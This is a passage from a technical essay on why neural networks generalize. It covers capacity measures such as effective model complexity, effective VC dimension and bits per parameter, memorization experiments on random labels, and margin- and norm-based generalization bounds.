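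One reader asked in the comments what results would have supported the older theories. The essay's author answered that random labels would have had to be much harder to fit, taking perhaps 100 times as many steps, or impossible to fit for datasets of the size on which networks generalize. In the experiments, random labels slowed fitting by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. The experiments are a fair test of whether limited capacity explains generalization, though no result could have refuted the theorems themselves.

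Another commenter objected that learning theory already had tools that avoid the problem. *Understanding Machine Learning*, published two years before the experiments, covers nonuniform learning, in which the guarantee differs from one classifier to another within the same class. Before training, we assign each classifier a description in binary digits, with short descriptions for the kinds we expect to work. If a classifier's description has k digits, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error exceeds its training error by at most

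√((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

and this holds for all classifiers at once. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, a classifier with a description of 1,000 digits has a gap of at most 0.083. Fitting 50,000 random ten-class labels almost always takes a description of about 166,000 digits, for which the bound is 1.07. So a single theorem, applied to one class, gives a useful guarantee for the simple classifier and none for the memorizing one.

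Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recommends bounds of this type for large networks because they depend on which classifiers are likely rather than on how many there are. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) had already concluded from Zhang and colleagues' work that a bound must favor the models training would plausibly produce on real data. The essay's sequel, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, concedes that the random-label experiments left room for bounds that depend on the trained network, but attacks those bounds on other grounds. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, published by the same author days later, is kinder to the study of infinitely wide or deep networks, a different branch of the field.

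## How much data can a trained network fit?

The random-label experiments did not establish the most data a network can memorize. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, looked for this limit by training networks on larger and larger samples until the networks failed to fit one.

"Just How Flexible Are Neural Networks in Practice?" tests the common belief that a network can fit at least as many examples as it has parameters. The paper criticizes the VC dimension and similar measures for ignoring the training procedure and leading to vacuous bounds. It does not analyze shattered sets, so its results are no evidence about how unusual such sets are.

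Some simple models can normally fit as many examples as they have trainable weights. Suppose training adjusts only the p weights of a network's last layer and minimizes the squared error. Fitting n examples then means solving n linear equations in p unknowns, which is normally possible up to n = p. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) describes this threshold as the usual finding of modern research. If training adjusts all the layers, the equations are no longer linear, and gradient descent may stop at weights that don't solve them even when a solution exists.

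### Effective model complexity

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues took their measure from research on double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, define a training procedure T as anything that takes a labeled sample and returns a classifier. The term covers the architecture, the optimizer and the length of training. The effective model complexity (EMC) of T is

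EMC = max { n : E[training error of T on n examples from D] ≤ ε },

where D is the source of the data and ε is a small tolerance. The average E runs over random samples of size n.

Suppose a procedure has an average training error of 0% on 1,000 examples, 3% on 2,000, 8% on 4,000, and 20% on 8,000 or more. With ε = 0.1, its EMC is at least 4,000 but below 8,000. With ε = 0, its EMC is below 2,000. Nakkiran and colleagues use ε = 0.1 but admit that they have no principled way to choose it.

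The VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis class, while the effective model complexity (EMC) also depends on the training procedure and the true labels. Training the same network for longer raises its EMC, and adding wrong labels or data augmentation lowers it, but none of these changes affects the VC dimension.

Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that test error peaks where the effective model complexity (EMC) is about equal to the number of training examples. They suggest that at that point the network can reach essentially only one classifier that fits the data, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels ruins its predictions on other inputs. A much larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels without much harm to its other predictions.

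They varied three things to test this:

- **Network size.** They trained image-recognition networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong. The peak in test error came where the networks were just large enough to fit the training set.
- **Training time.** With 20% wrong labels, the test error of a large network fell, rose and fell again during a single training run.
- **Sample size.** Some translation models did worse when trained on 18,000 examples than on 4,000, because the extra data moved them closer to the peak.

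Changing the share of wrong labels moved the peak. Neither the VC dimension nor Rademacher complexity can predict this, because neither depends on the true labels. The conjecture remains informal, since Nakkiran and colleagues can't specify how far the EMC must be from the sample size before a larger network will certainly help. But it holds exactly in a model where training adjusts only the last layer. In that model, the EMC equals the number of trained weights, and the peak occurs when the number of examples equals it too. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) also finds that the peak and the EMC appear to coincide in a solvable model whose units square their inputs.

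The definition fails for tasks that a network learns well. If the training error stays below 10% however large the sample, there is no largest n, and the EMC at ε = 0.1 is infinite. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues require a perfect fit instead, which makes an infinite EMC much less likely.

### Searching for the limit

For each network, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues searched for the EMC as follows:

1. Train the network on a small random sample until it reaches a minimum of the loss, the quantity that training reduces.
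2. If it classifies every training example correctly, start again from new random weights with a larger, freshly drawn sample.
3. Repeat until the network fails to fit a sample perfectly. The largest sample it fitted is the EMC.

A network can also fail to fit the data because training ended too soon, so each run had to pass three checks. The gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights, had to be close to zero. The loss had to go ten passes through the data without decreasing. Every eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, had to be at least −0.01. A clearly negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downward in some direction, so the network is at a saddle point rather than a minimum.

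These checks are stricter than training for a fixed number of passes, but they still involve judgment. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues set the gradient threshold by hand for each type of network, after looking at runs on samples small enough to fit easily. The loss check is weaker than it looks because their learning rate shrank during training, and a loss also stops falling when the steps become tiny.

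The experiments covered plain networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), convolutional neural networks (CNNs), and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to each other. The data included handwritten digits, small photographs, and tables of forest, census and credit records.

A network may fit all of a small dataset such as CIFAR-10 before the search finds the network's limit, so Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also used ImageNet-20MS, a set of 20 million synthetic images. The whole study took about 3,000 GPU hours.

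### Fewer examples than parameters

Networks could usually fit far fewer examples than they had parameters. The main exception was CNNs trained on semantic labels, which could fit more examples than their parameter count would suggest. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conclude that counting parameters is not a useful way to predict how much data a network can fit, or to tell whether it has too many parameters for its data.

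The number of weights in a network can greatly overstate how much data it can fit. A network with millions of weights is only a linear classifier if all its units are linear. For images with 3,072 input numbers, such a classifier has 3,073 effective parameters, and by Cover's formula it can typically fit random two-class labels on about 6,100 images, however many weights the network has. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that networks with ReLU units fitted considerably more data than networks with linear units or with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function.

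CNNs fitted more data than MLPs and vision transformers of the same size, even with random labels, so their advantage can't come only from recognizing objects better. Adding layers raised the EMC more than widening existing ones, which is consistent with theoretical results on depth. In theory, some networks can also memorize N separated points with only about √N parameters, but no trained network came close to that.

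Two experiments suggest that standard networks use their parameters inefficiently. The first used subspace training, in which the optimizer adjusts a short list of numbers and a fixed random projection turns them into changes to all the weights. Networks trained this way fitted considerably more examples per adjustable number than standard networks fitted per weight, with both semantic and random labels.

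The second experiment replaced each 32-bit weight with four 8-bit weights, keeping the total number of bits the same. The resulting CNN could fit one randomly labeled example for every four weights, or 32 bits. If the labels come from ten classes, each random label carries 3.3 bits of information, so the network used only about a tenth of its storage for labels.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also tested training methods meant to improve performance on new data. Weight decay and label smoothing, which trains the network toward less extreme outputs, both lowered the EMC. Sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss, improved performance on new data without reducing the network's ability to memorize, since the EMC did not fall even on random labels.

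### Semantic labels and random labels

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights after each small batch of examples, while full-batch gradient descent uses the whole dataset for every step. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that SGD could fit more semantically labeled data than full-batch descent, although many researchers think that the randomness of SGD restrains a network. This advantage disappeared with random labels, so SGD seems to find patterns that make correctly labeled data easier to fit, rather than increase a network's ability to memorize.

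They used this comparison to predict generalization. For a range of CNNs and MLPs, they measured the EMC with semantic and with random labels, then compared the percentage increase from random to semantic with each network's generalization gap. Networks with a larger increase had a smaller gap, with a correlation of −0.93 for CNNs and −0.87 for MLPs.

Unlike the VC dimension, this predictor depends on whether the labels are real or random, because the increase in EMC is by definition zero for random labels.

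Some relationship of this kind is to be expected, however. A network that has learned the pattern in its data will get most new examples right without having to memorize them. Suppose, as a rough model, that a network can store a fixed number of bits about its training labels and that the pattern itself costs nothing to store. If the pattern gives the wrong answer for a share e of new examples, and the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine classes, correcting them takes on average

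−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) + e log₂ 9

bits per example. A random label takes 3.32 bits.

| Error on new examples | Bits per label | Examples fitted, compared with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (guessing) | 3.32 | the same number |
| 50% | 2.58 | 1.3 times as many |
| 25% | 1.60 | 2.1 times as many |
| 5% | 0.44 | 7.5 times as many |

In this model, the extra capacity on semantic labels follows from the error on new examples. A network that fits its training set perfectly has a generalization gap equal to that error, so the increase in EMC and the gap measure nearly the same thing. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues similarly describe generalization as raising the EMC. The correlation therefore does more to support the soundness of the measurements than to explain why some networks generalize.

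They also conclude that the result confirms PAC-Bayes theory, which gives better guarantees to classifiers that were likely before training. In that theory, a flexible model can generalize if it gives correct labelings much more prior probability than random ones. The experiment is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it, because the researchers counted the examples each network could fit and didn't measure those probabilities.

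The correlations also come from two families of networks and include no vision transformers. The precision of each correlation depends on how many networks it covers. For example, a correlation of −0.87 based on ten networks would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.53 to −0.97.

The difference between the two kinds of label has some theoretical support. *The Nuclear Route* (2025) analyzes networks with squaring units fitted to labels from a smaller network of the same type. In most of the cases it covers, these networks can fit strictly more examples than they can with random labels, and the ratio of examples to parameters does not determine the maximum.

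Random-label accuracy alone is a poor predictor of test accuracy. Becker and colleagues found that dropout, weight decay and label smoothing all made their extra layer worse at predicting random labels. But on CIFAR-100, directly penalizing such predictions lowered test accuracy and left training accuracy unchanged. The penalty removed something useful, possibly because rare kinds of images have to be memorized one by one.

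### What a failure to fit proves

If a network fits 100,000 randomly labeled images, its class contains a classifier that produces those labels. If training fails at 200,000, the class may still contain a classifier that fits them. The EMC for one set of labels is therefore at most a lower bound on what the class can represent, and it can be far too low. The sine classifier has infinite VC dimension, but trying a trillion random values of its parameter would typically fit only about 40 points. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures how much random data networks can store and describes each maximum as an achieved value, not an upper limit for the architecture.

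That limitation matters little to Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, who want to know what training can find. Earlier work had shown a gap between the functions that networks can represent and those they learn. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* counts the combinations of active and inactive units that a network uses across its inputs. The largest possible number grows exponentially with depth. But at the start of training, the average number is at most about the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension, whatever the depth. It stays near that level during training, even when the network is trained to memorize.

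#### Is a larger sample always harder to fit?

The search stops at the first failure, so it can miss the largest sample that the procedure can fit, because larger samples aren't always harder. In phase retrieval, for example, the task is to recover a hidden signal from measurements that give magnitudes but not signs. *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020) found that gradient descent gets stuck at poor solutions when there are too few measurements. With more measurements, those solutions become saddle points with a downhill path toward the true signal. A search that started with a single measurement would succeed at first, then fail and stop before reaching the sample sizes at which training succeeds again. *Global convergence of gradient descent for phase retrieval* (2024) likewise found that convergence seems to speed up as measurements are added.

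In phase retrieval, the model can represent the true rule exactly, so more data help identify it. Random labels follow no rule, so the assumption is safer for them. Even then, the number of passes through the data needed to fit a sample can fall as the sample grows. For one of their wider networks, Attri and Guth summarized the number of passes needed to get 95% of the training labels right with the formula a + b/n, where n is the number of images. For random labels on photographs, a is about 35 and b about 75,000, which gives 59 passes for 3,125 images and 36 for 50,000. A search that allowed only 50 passes would therefore fail to fit the 3,125 images, although the same network could fit 16 times as many.

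Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues largely avoid this problem by training until the loss settles. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* avoids the first-failure problem differently, by training each model on random datasets of eight sizes and taking the best result.

#### The effect of tuning

The measured limit also depends on the training settings. Attri and Guth trained CNNs of eight widths on datasets of five sizes, using true labels, random labels or images made of random pixels. They trained each combination twice, once with a fixed batch size and learning rate and once with both growing in proportion to the dataset. When both grew, one of the wider networks failed to memorize 12,500 or more random-pixel images within 100 passes through the data. With the batch size fixed at 108, larger sets of these images took fewer passes to memorize than smaller ones.

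Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tuned the settings for each network, but they searched a wider range for some optimizers than for others. They chose SGD's learning rate from a tenfold range, 0.001 to 0.01, and the learning rates for Adam and its variant AdamW from a thousandfold range. They acknowledge that they tried only a few settings for each of the many factors they explored, and that different criteria for a perfect fit might give somewhat different values. Differences between optimizers are therefore less certain than the large gap between the number of parameters and the number of examples fitted.

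Attri and Guth's study is the closest to an independent check, although it used one small type of CNN and ran each combination of settings once. It supports the finding that true labels are easier to fit than random ones. With fixed settings, the width needed to memorize random labels grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images. The number of parameters in these networks grows with about the square of the width, so the number needed grew as about the 0.8 power, and doubling the number of images took about 1.7 times as many parameters. For true labels, the power was between 0.4 and 0.8.

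The two studies reached conflicting results on noise. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that both CNNs and MLPs could fit more examples when Gaussian noise replaced the images. Like Zhang and colleagues, they suggest that this is because noise images are farther apart. In Attri and Guth's experiments, random pixels were the hardest data to memorize, and the number of parameters needed grew at least in proportion to the number of images.

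The limit of 100 passes may account for part of the difference. Attri and Guth report that training on random pixels was sometimes unstable, but when their wide network did fit large sets of them with fixed settings, it needed slightly fewer passes than for random labels. Scrambling the pixels of the photographs had a clearer effect in Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' tests. It lowered the EMC of CNNs, whose filters rely on neighboring pixels, but not that of MLPs, whose design does not take into account which pixels are neighbors.

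#### No guarantee on error

Unlike the VC dimension, the EMC has no theorem that converts it into a bound on error. A network with an EMC of 100,000 that trains on 10,000 examples could have almost any error rate on new data. The comparison between semantic and random labels is more informative, but it requires many training runs for each network. Testing a single trained network on 10,000 new labeled examples measures its error rate to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence.

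## In what other ways has capacity been measured?

The VC dimension of most practical classifiers is hard or impossible to work out by hand, so researchers tried to measure capacity by experiment long before anyone defined the EMC. They counted different things, but they all trained a model on data whose pattern they had deliberately corrupted.

### An effective VC dimension

A flexible class contains classifiers that do well on one sample and badly on another from the same source, and a rigid class does not. Vapnik, Levin and LeCun (1994), in *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine*, used this difference to estimate the VC dimension. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds*, set out the procedure:

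1. Generate 2n labeled examples and split them into two halves.
2. Flip every label in the second half.
3. Train the classifier on both halves together.
4. Go back to the original labels, compute the error on each half, and record the difference.
5. Repeat this many times, average the differences, and do the same for several values of n.

To find a classifier whose error rates differ greatly between the two halves of the data, one can flip the labels in the second half and train as usual. A classifier that fits the altered data well gets most of the first half right and most of the second half wrong, judged by the original labels. If it misclassifies a share e of all the altered data, its error rates on the two halves differ by 1 − 2e.

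Vapnik and colleagues then fitted a theoretical curve to the averages. For a class of VC dimension h, the curve is

Φ(n) = 0.16 · (L/t) · (√(1 + 1.2·t/L) + 1), with L = ln(2n/h) + 1 and t = n/h − 0.149.

For n below h/2 the curve equals 1, since the class may then be able to fit all 2n altered labels. It falls to 0.72 at n = h, 0.49 at n = 2h and 0.19 at n = 10h. Suppose a classifier gets 30 of 200 altered examples wrong, so that n = 100. The difference is then 1 − 2(30/200) = 0.70, which matches the curve when h is about 94. A single measurement is noisy, so the method averages measurements at each of several sample sizes and picks the h whose curve best fits all the averages.

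In the 1994 tests, the method recovered the known VC dimension of linear classifiers no matter how the researchers generated the artificial data. But McDonald and colleagues warn that the method can fail if the data are too regular or the examples depend on each other.

McDonald and colleagues also proved that the estimate is close to the true value with high probability, and that it can replace the true value in an error bound if we add a small margin. But if we know that the VC dimension is at most 100 and want to be 95% sure that the estimate is within 1 of it, the theorem requires more than two billion training runs. The theorem also assumes that the curve gives the average difference exactly.

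That assumption is doubtful. *Use Of Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension in Model Selection* (2018) questions the derivation of the curve because it conditions on an event whose probability tends to zero. Cover's formula also casts doubt on the assumption. With 1,000 randomly labeled examples in each half, a linear classifier with 1,000 parameters can produce half of all labelings of the 2,000 examples and comes very close to most of the others. The largest possible difference is therefore near 1, but the curve gives 0.72. Fitting the labels by least squares, which doesn't search for the fewest errors, would give about 0.68, so the curve seems to describe a typical training method rather than the best the class can do. If so, better training would raise the estimate even though the VC dimension of the class had not changed.

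*Measuring the VC-Dimension Using Optimized Experimental Design* adds a practical problem, which is that random variation between samples can make the estimate inaccurate.

Vapnik himself had reservations in the same year. Bottou, Cortes and Vapnik (1994) pointed out in *On the Effective VC Dimension* that the idea assumes generalization error depends on the number of examples through a formula like the VC bound. They thought this assumption needed serious discussion, because the VC bound "widely overestimates the generalization error". They instead bounded the difference between the error on a training set and the error on a particular test set, which gave a much tighter interval.

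The method is harder to apply to neural networks than to linear classifiers. Training may stop well short of the best fit, which makes the estimate too low. Also, if a network can memorize 50,000 randomly labeled photographs, the difference would be 1 at every sample size up to 25,000 per half, so the method would establish only that h is at least about 50,000.

### Training accuracy on random labels

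In *The Label Recorder Method*, Rong, Khant and colleagues measure capacity without a curve. They shuffle the labels of a dataset, train a classifier on it and record its accuracy on the same data. The label recording score is the average accuracy over many shuffles. The method doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, so it works for any type of classifier.

The researchers used 300 images of handwritten digits, half zeros and half ones, and repeated every measurement 500 times. They also ran the test on numbers drawn at random. Guessing would score 0.50.

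| Classifier | Shuffled digits | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, one question deep | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Decision tree, six questions deep | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree, eleven questions deep | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression (a linear classifier) | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Vote of the six nearest training points | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Label of the nearest training point | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Deeper trees scored higher. Scores were also generally higher on the random numbers than on the digits, which Rong and colleagues suggest is because the digits lie in tight clusters. The average distance from a digit to the nearest one with a different label was 16.6 after shuffling, compared with 39.4 for the random numbers. This agrees with the theory that points are easier to memorize when they are farther apart.

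Rong and colleagues convert a score into a number of memorized examples by assuming that the classifier knows some labels and guesses the rest. With two classes, a score of A on d examples corresponds to d(2A − 1) memorized ones, or 96 of the 300 digits for logistic regression. Rademacher complexity would measure the same factor, 2A − 1, if training always found the best classifier in the class.

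The conversion can mislead, as a classifier that takes a vote of six neighbors shows. When it classifies a training point, one vote is the point's own and the other five are random. The point gets its correct label if at least three of the five agree with it, and half the time if exactly two do. The probability of a correct label is therefore (16 + 5)/32, or 0.656, for a dataset of any size. By the formula, the classifier has memorized 94 of 300 examples or 1,562 of 5,000, although it follows the same rule in both cases.

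For the other classifiers in the test, the score fell as the dataset grew, so a score means little without the dataset size. The score also can't rise above 1, and Zhang and colleagues' networks all had training accuracies of at least 99% on 50,000 random labels, so it would barely distinguish between them.

### Bits per parameter

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The more probable a text is under the model, the fewer binary digits (bits) it takes to encode the text using the model. A text of probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

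*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures capacity by training GPT-style models on strings of tokens drawn at random. These strings have no grammar to learn and carry no information about each other, so a model can encode a training string in fewer bits only by storing something about that string. For example, a string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 704 bits. If the trained model encodes it in 200 bits, it has stored 504. The total stored across all training strings rises with the size of the dataset and then levels off. Dividing the highest total by the number of parameters gives the capacity in bits per parameter.

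The result was about 3.6 bits per weight. Models with 16-bit weights stored 3.51 bits, or 22% of the bits in a weight, and models with 32-bit weights stored 3.83, or 12%. Doubling the precision raised the amount stored per weight by only 9%. Trained models thus stay far below the bit-counting limit on shattering. The convolutional networks of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used a similar share, about a tenth, to store random image labels.

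Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, obtained nearly the same figure with a model of 2.2 million parameters. It stored 3.95 bits per parameter, enough for about 12,400 strings of 704 bits. The figure rose with longer training, from 3.04 after 16,000 steps to 3.62 after 64,000, and was still rising slowly at 256,000. All such figures are therefore lower bounds on what a model can store.

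Tan and colleagues mainly studied LoRA adapters, small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen model. On the same small model, these adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, and the amount depended on more than the number of parameters. For example, two adapters had about 37,000 parameters each, but the one attached to the layers that process each token separately stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while the one attached to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stored 2.03.

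Scale mattered even more when the frozen model had random weights. An adapter on such a model stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The output layer, which training could not change, produced numbers so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added a single trainable number that multiplied the outputs, the measured capacity rose more than fourfold, to 3.23 bits per parameter, although the adapter had about 197,000 parameters already.

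The measured capacity also depends on the type of data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* applies the same idea to small transformers that learn one random label for each short input, and reports only 0.785 bits per parameter.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the assumption that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They attribute earlier findings of proportional growth to short training and limited tuning. They trained models to memorize random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), with up to 40,000 passes through the data and an automated search for good training settings. Across 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the number of facts that a one-layer transformer could memorize grew exponentially with its width, while the number of weights in the layer grows only with the square of the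 width.

This result may not get around the bit-counting limit, because the parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every entity and relation. Basareh and colleagues train this table too, and it grows with the number of facts N. If the number of entities grows in proportion to N, the total number of parameters is of order N log N, because the width grows like log N. N random facts about that many entities also contain about N log N bits, so the number of bits per parameter could stay constant while the layer itself hardly grows.

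### Effective degrees of freedom

Statisticians measure the flexibility of a fitted model by how strongly its predictions respond to the labels. For each example, they divide the change in the fitted value by the small change in that example's own label that caused it, then add these ratios over all examples. Jianming Ye called this sum the generalized degrees of freedom in 1998. A model that always predicts the average label has one degree of freedom, because changing one of n labels moves each prediction by 1/n of the change. A linear regression has as many degrees of freedom as parameters. A model that reproduces every label exactly, whatever the labels are, has n.

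Two-class labels can't change by a small amount, so Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, flip them instead:

1. Flip a random 10% of the labels and train the network again.
2. Flip a different 10% of the original labels, and continue until every label has had one turn.
3. Repeat the whole cycle 100 times.
4. For each example, fit a straight line that relates its predicted value to its label across all the runs. The slope is the example's contribution, and the sum of the slopes is the estimate.

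They tested networks with one hidden layer on 200 examples whose labels had nothing to do with the inputs. These are the results for ten hidden units, with two strengths of weight decay:

| Inputs | Weights | Degrees of freedom, weak decay | Degrees of freedom, strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two yes/no variables | 41 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Four yes/no variables | 61 | 15.1 | 6.5 |
| Two continuous variables | 41 | 39.1 | 6.6 |
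| Four continuous variables | 61 | 100.0 | 39.1 |
| Eight continuous variables | 101 | 178.4 | 116.4 |

Two yes/no variables have only four combinations, so the network can give at most four different predictions, and the estimate stays below 4. With continuous inputs, the same 41 weights give ten times as many degrees of freedom. In the last row the estimate is well above the number of weights, which is possible because a model can often fit more labels than it has parameters, as Cover's linear classifiers do. A model that fit all 200 labels would have an estimate of 200.

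Zhou and Landsittel compared this with an older estimate, which measures how much worse the model fits held-out data than its training data. For the network in the last row with weak decay, the older method gave 404 effective parameters, twice the number of examples, and its results varied far more. On real data from 189 births, a network that predicted low birth weight from eight variables had 125 degrees of freedom by the new estimate and 270 effective parameters by the old one. For the best-predicting model, which used only the mother's weight and her history of premature labor, the new estimate was 9.3 and the old one was 8.8.

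Each estimate takes 1,000 training runs, which is easy for ten hidden units but impractical for a large image network. A low estimate also does not show that a network has found a real pattern. With ten inputs, ten hidden units, 1,000 examples and weak decay, the estimate was about 100 higher for labels generated by a network of the same kind than for coin-toss labels. In the smallest networks, the difference was slight or reversed.

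### How the measures compare

The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which both ignore the training procedure, are the two measures whose guarantees need no extra assumptions about training or fitted curves.

| Measure | Depends on the inputs? | Depends on the labels? | Depends on training? | Guarantee for new data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | no | no | no | yes, for every source |
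| Rademacher complexity | yes | no | no | yes, for the source of the sample |
| Effective VC dimension (1994) | hardly, in tests | hardly, in tests | yes | only if the fitted curve is exact |
| EMC | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Label recording score | yes | no, always random | yes | no |
| Bits per parameter | no, always random strings | no, always random strings | yes | no |
| Effective degrees of freedom | yes | yes | yes | no |

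## Do bounds based on the trained network do better?

Measures based on an actual training run, such as the EMC, give no guarantee about performance on new data. Other research provides such a guarantee through bounds that depend on the trained network. Ideally, the bound would be small for a network that has learned a pattern and large for one that has memorized random labels, even though both belong to the same hypothesis class.

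### Shattering with room to spare

Most classifiers compute a number and output the label 1 if it is positive. The margin at a point is how far this number is from zero on the correct side. The VC dimension ignores margins, so a classifier that barely gets a point right counts as much as one that gets it right by a wide margin.

The fat-shattering dimension counts only labelings that functions achieve with a margin. A class of functions shatters a set of points with margin γ if we can assign each point a fixed level so that, for every labeling, some function in the class is at least γ above the level at each point labeled 1 and at least γ below it at each point labeled 0. The fat-shattering dimension at γ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters with margin γ.

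A linear classifier computes w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. Doubling the weights doubles every margin without moving the boundary, so a margin means something only if the weights have a limited size. Suppose that w has length at most 1 and that every point lies within distance R of the origin. Then the class shatters at most R²/γ² points with margin γ. The proof is short if all the levels are zero and the labels are +1 and −1:

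1. For every labeling σ₁, …, σₙ, some w satisfies σᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ at each of the n points. Adding these up gives w·(σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ) ≥ nγ.
2. Since w has length at most 1, the vector σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ has length at least nγ, whatever the labeling.
3. Now choose the signs by tossing coins. The cross terms average out to zero, so the squared length of the vector is on average the sum of the squared lengths of the points, which is at most nR². For some labeling, the length is therefore at most R√n.
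4. It follows that nγ ≤ R√n, so n ≤ R²/γ².

If all points lie within radius R = 1 and must be separated with margin γ = 0.1, a linear classifier can shatter at most R²/γ² = 100 points, even if each point has a million coordinates. Without the margin requirement, its VC dimension would be a million. In the error bound, R²/γ² replaces the VC dimension. Apart from a constant, the true error is at most the share of training points with a margin below γ, plus R/(γ√n), where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, the second term is 0.045, compared with 4.5 in the VC version.

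Requiring a margin makes it harder for a classifier to store labels in fine digits. In the smaller digit-reading network, two row numbers that differ by 1/1,024 give opposite labels to a whole row of points. A linear classifier with margin 0.1 must keep its outputs for opposite labels at least 0.2 apart, about 200 times that difference. The margin also allows some rounding of the weights, because changing w by a vector shorter than γ/R can't flip any label.

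However, the later layers of a network can amplify a tiny difference until the output has a large margin. The steep ramps in the digit-reading network do this, and so does a sine wave with a huge α. For almost any set of points and any labeling, some α brings the sine close to +1 or −1 at every point, so a margin alone doesn't limit how many points the sine class can shatter. If α can't exceed A, the slope of the wave is at most A, so points between 0 and 1 that are shattered with margin γ must be at least 2γ/A apart, and there can be at most 1 + A/(2γ) of them. A margin therefore rules out the fine-digit constructions only if the weights are also limited.

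### The same idea for deep networks

For a network, the corresponding limit comes from the spectral norm of each layer, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. The ReLU doesn't stretch anything, so the product of the spectral norms limits how fast the output can change as the input moves. In 2017 and 2018, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a group around Behnam Neyshabur used this product to prove error bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, write them in a common form. Apart from constants and logarithms, the true error is at most the share of training points with a margin below γ, plus

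(B·L·√h)/(γ√n) · (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖) · dist.

Here B is the length of the longest input, L the number of layers, h their width, and ‖Wₖ‖ the spectral norm of layer k. The factor dist measures how far training moved the weights from their random starting values, relative to the spectral norms.

Norm-based bounds can differ between two networks with the same architecture. But they multiply together the most that each layer can stretch a vector, and this product grows quickly with depth. Ten layers that can each double a vector's length contribute a factor of 1,024. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy evaluated the best norm-based bounds of the time on ordinarily trained networks and found that all of them were vacuous.

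A bound that is far too large could still be useful if it rose and fell with the true error. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this with networks of five layers and 1,024 units per layer, trained on handwritten digits until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As the size of the training set, n, grew, the test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43). The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. Both factors are in the numerators of the bounds, which rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data would cut the test error to less than a third and increase the bounds more than sixfold.

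Nagarajan and Kolter trained these networks on one image at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Still, the old VC bounds, though huge, shrink as 1/√n in every setting because the number of parameters doesn't change with the data.

### A good classifier with a bad dataset

Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence itself and support this with an example that can be worked out by hand. The first few coordinates of each input carry a weak signal, which points one way for the label +1 and the opposite way for −1. The other D coordinates are Gaussian noise, and D is much larger than the number of training examples n. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one training step, which sets its weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

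The classifier has now learned the signal, but it has also stored the noise of every training example. Multiplying its output by the correct label gives a score that is positive when the classifier is right. With D = 1,000n, the scores are roughly as follows:

| Data | From the signal | From the noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training points | 4 | +32 | 36 |
| New points | 4 | between −2 and +2, usually | about 4 |
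| Training points with the noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The noise in a new point has almost nothing in common with the stored noise, so the classifier gets only about 4 in 100,000 new points wrong. But if we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set, the classifier gets every point in it wrong.

Reversed Gaussian noise is still Gaussian noise, so the reversed dataset is as likely to occur as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share δ of datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, there is some training set for which neither it nor its reversed version is excluded. The classifier trained on the first has almost no true error but an error of 100% on the second, so the bound has to allow a gap of nearly 1.

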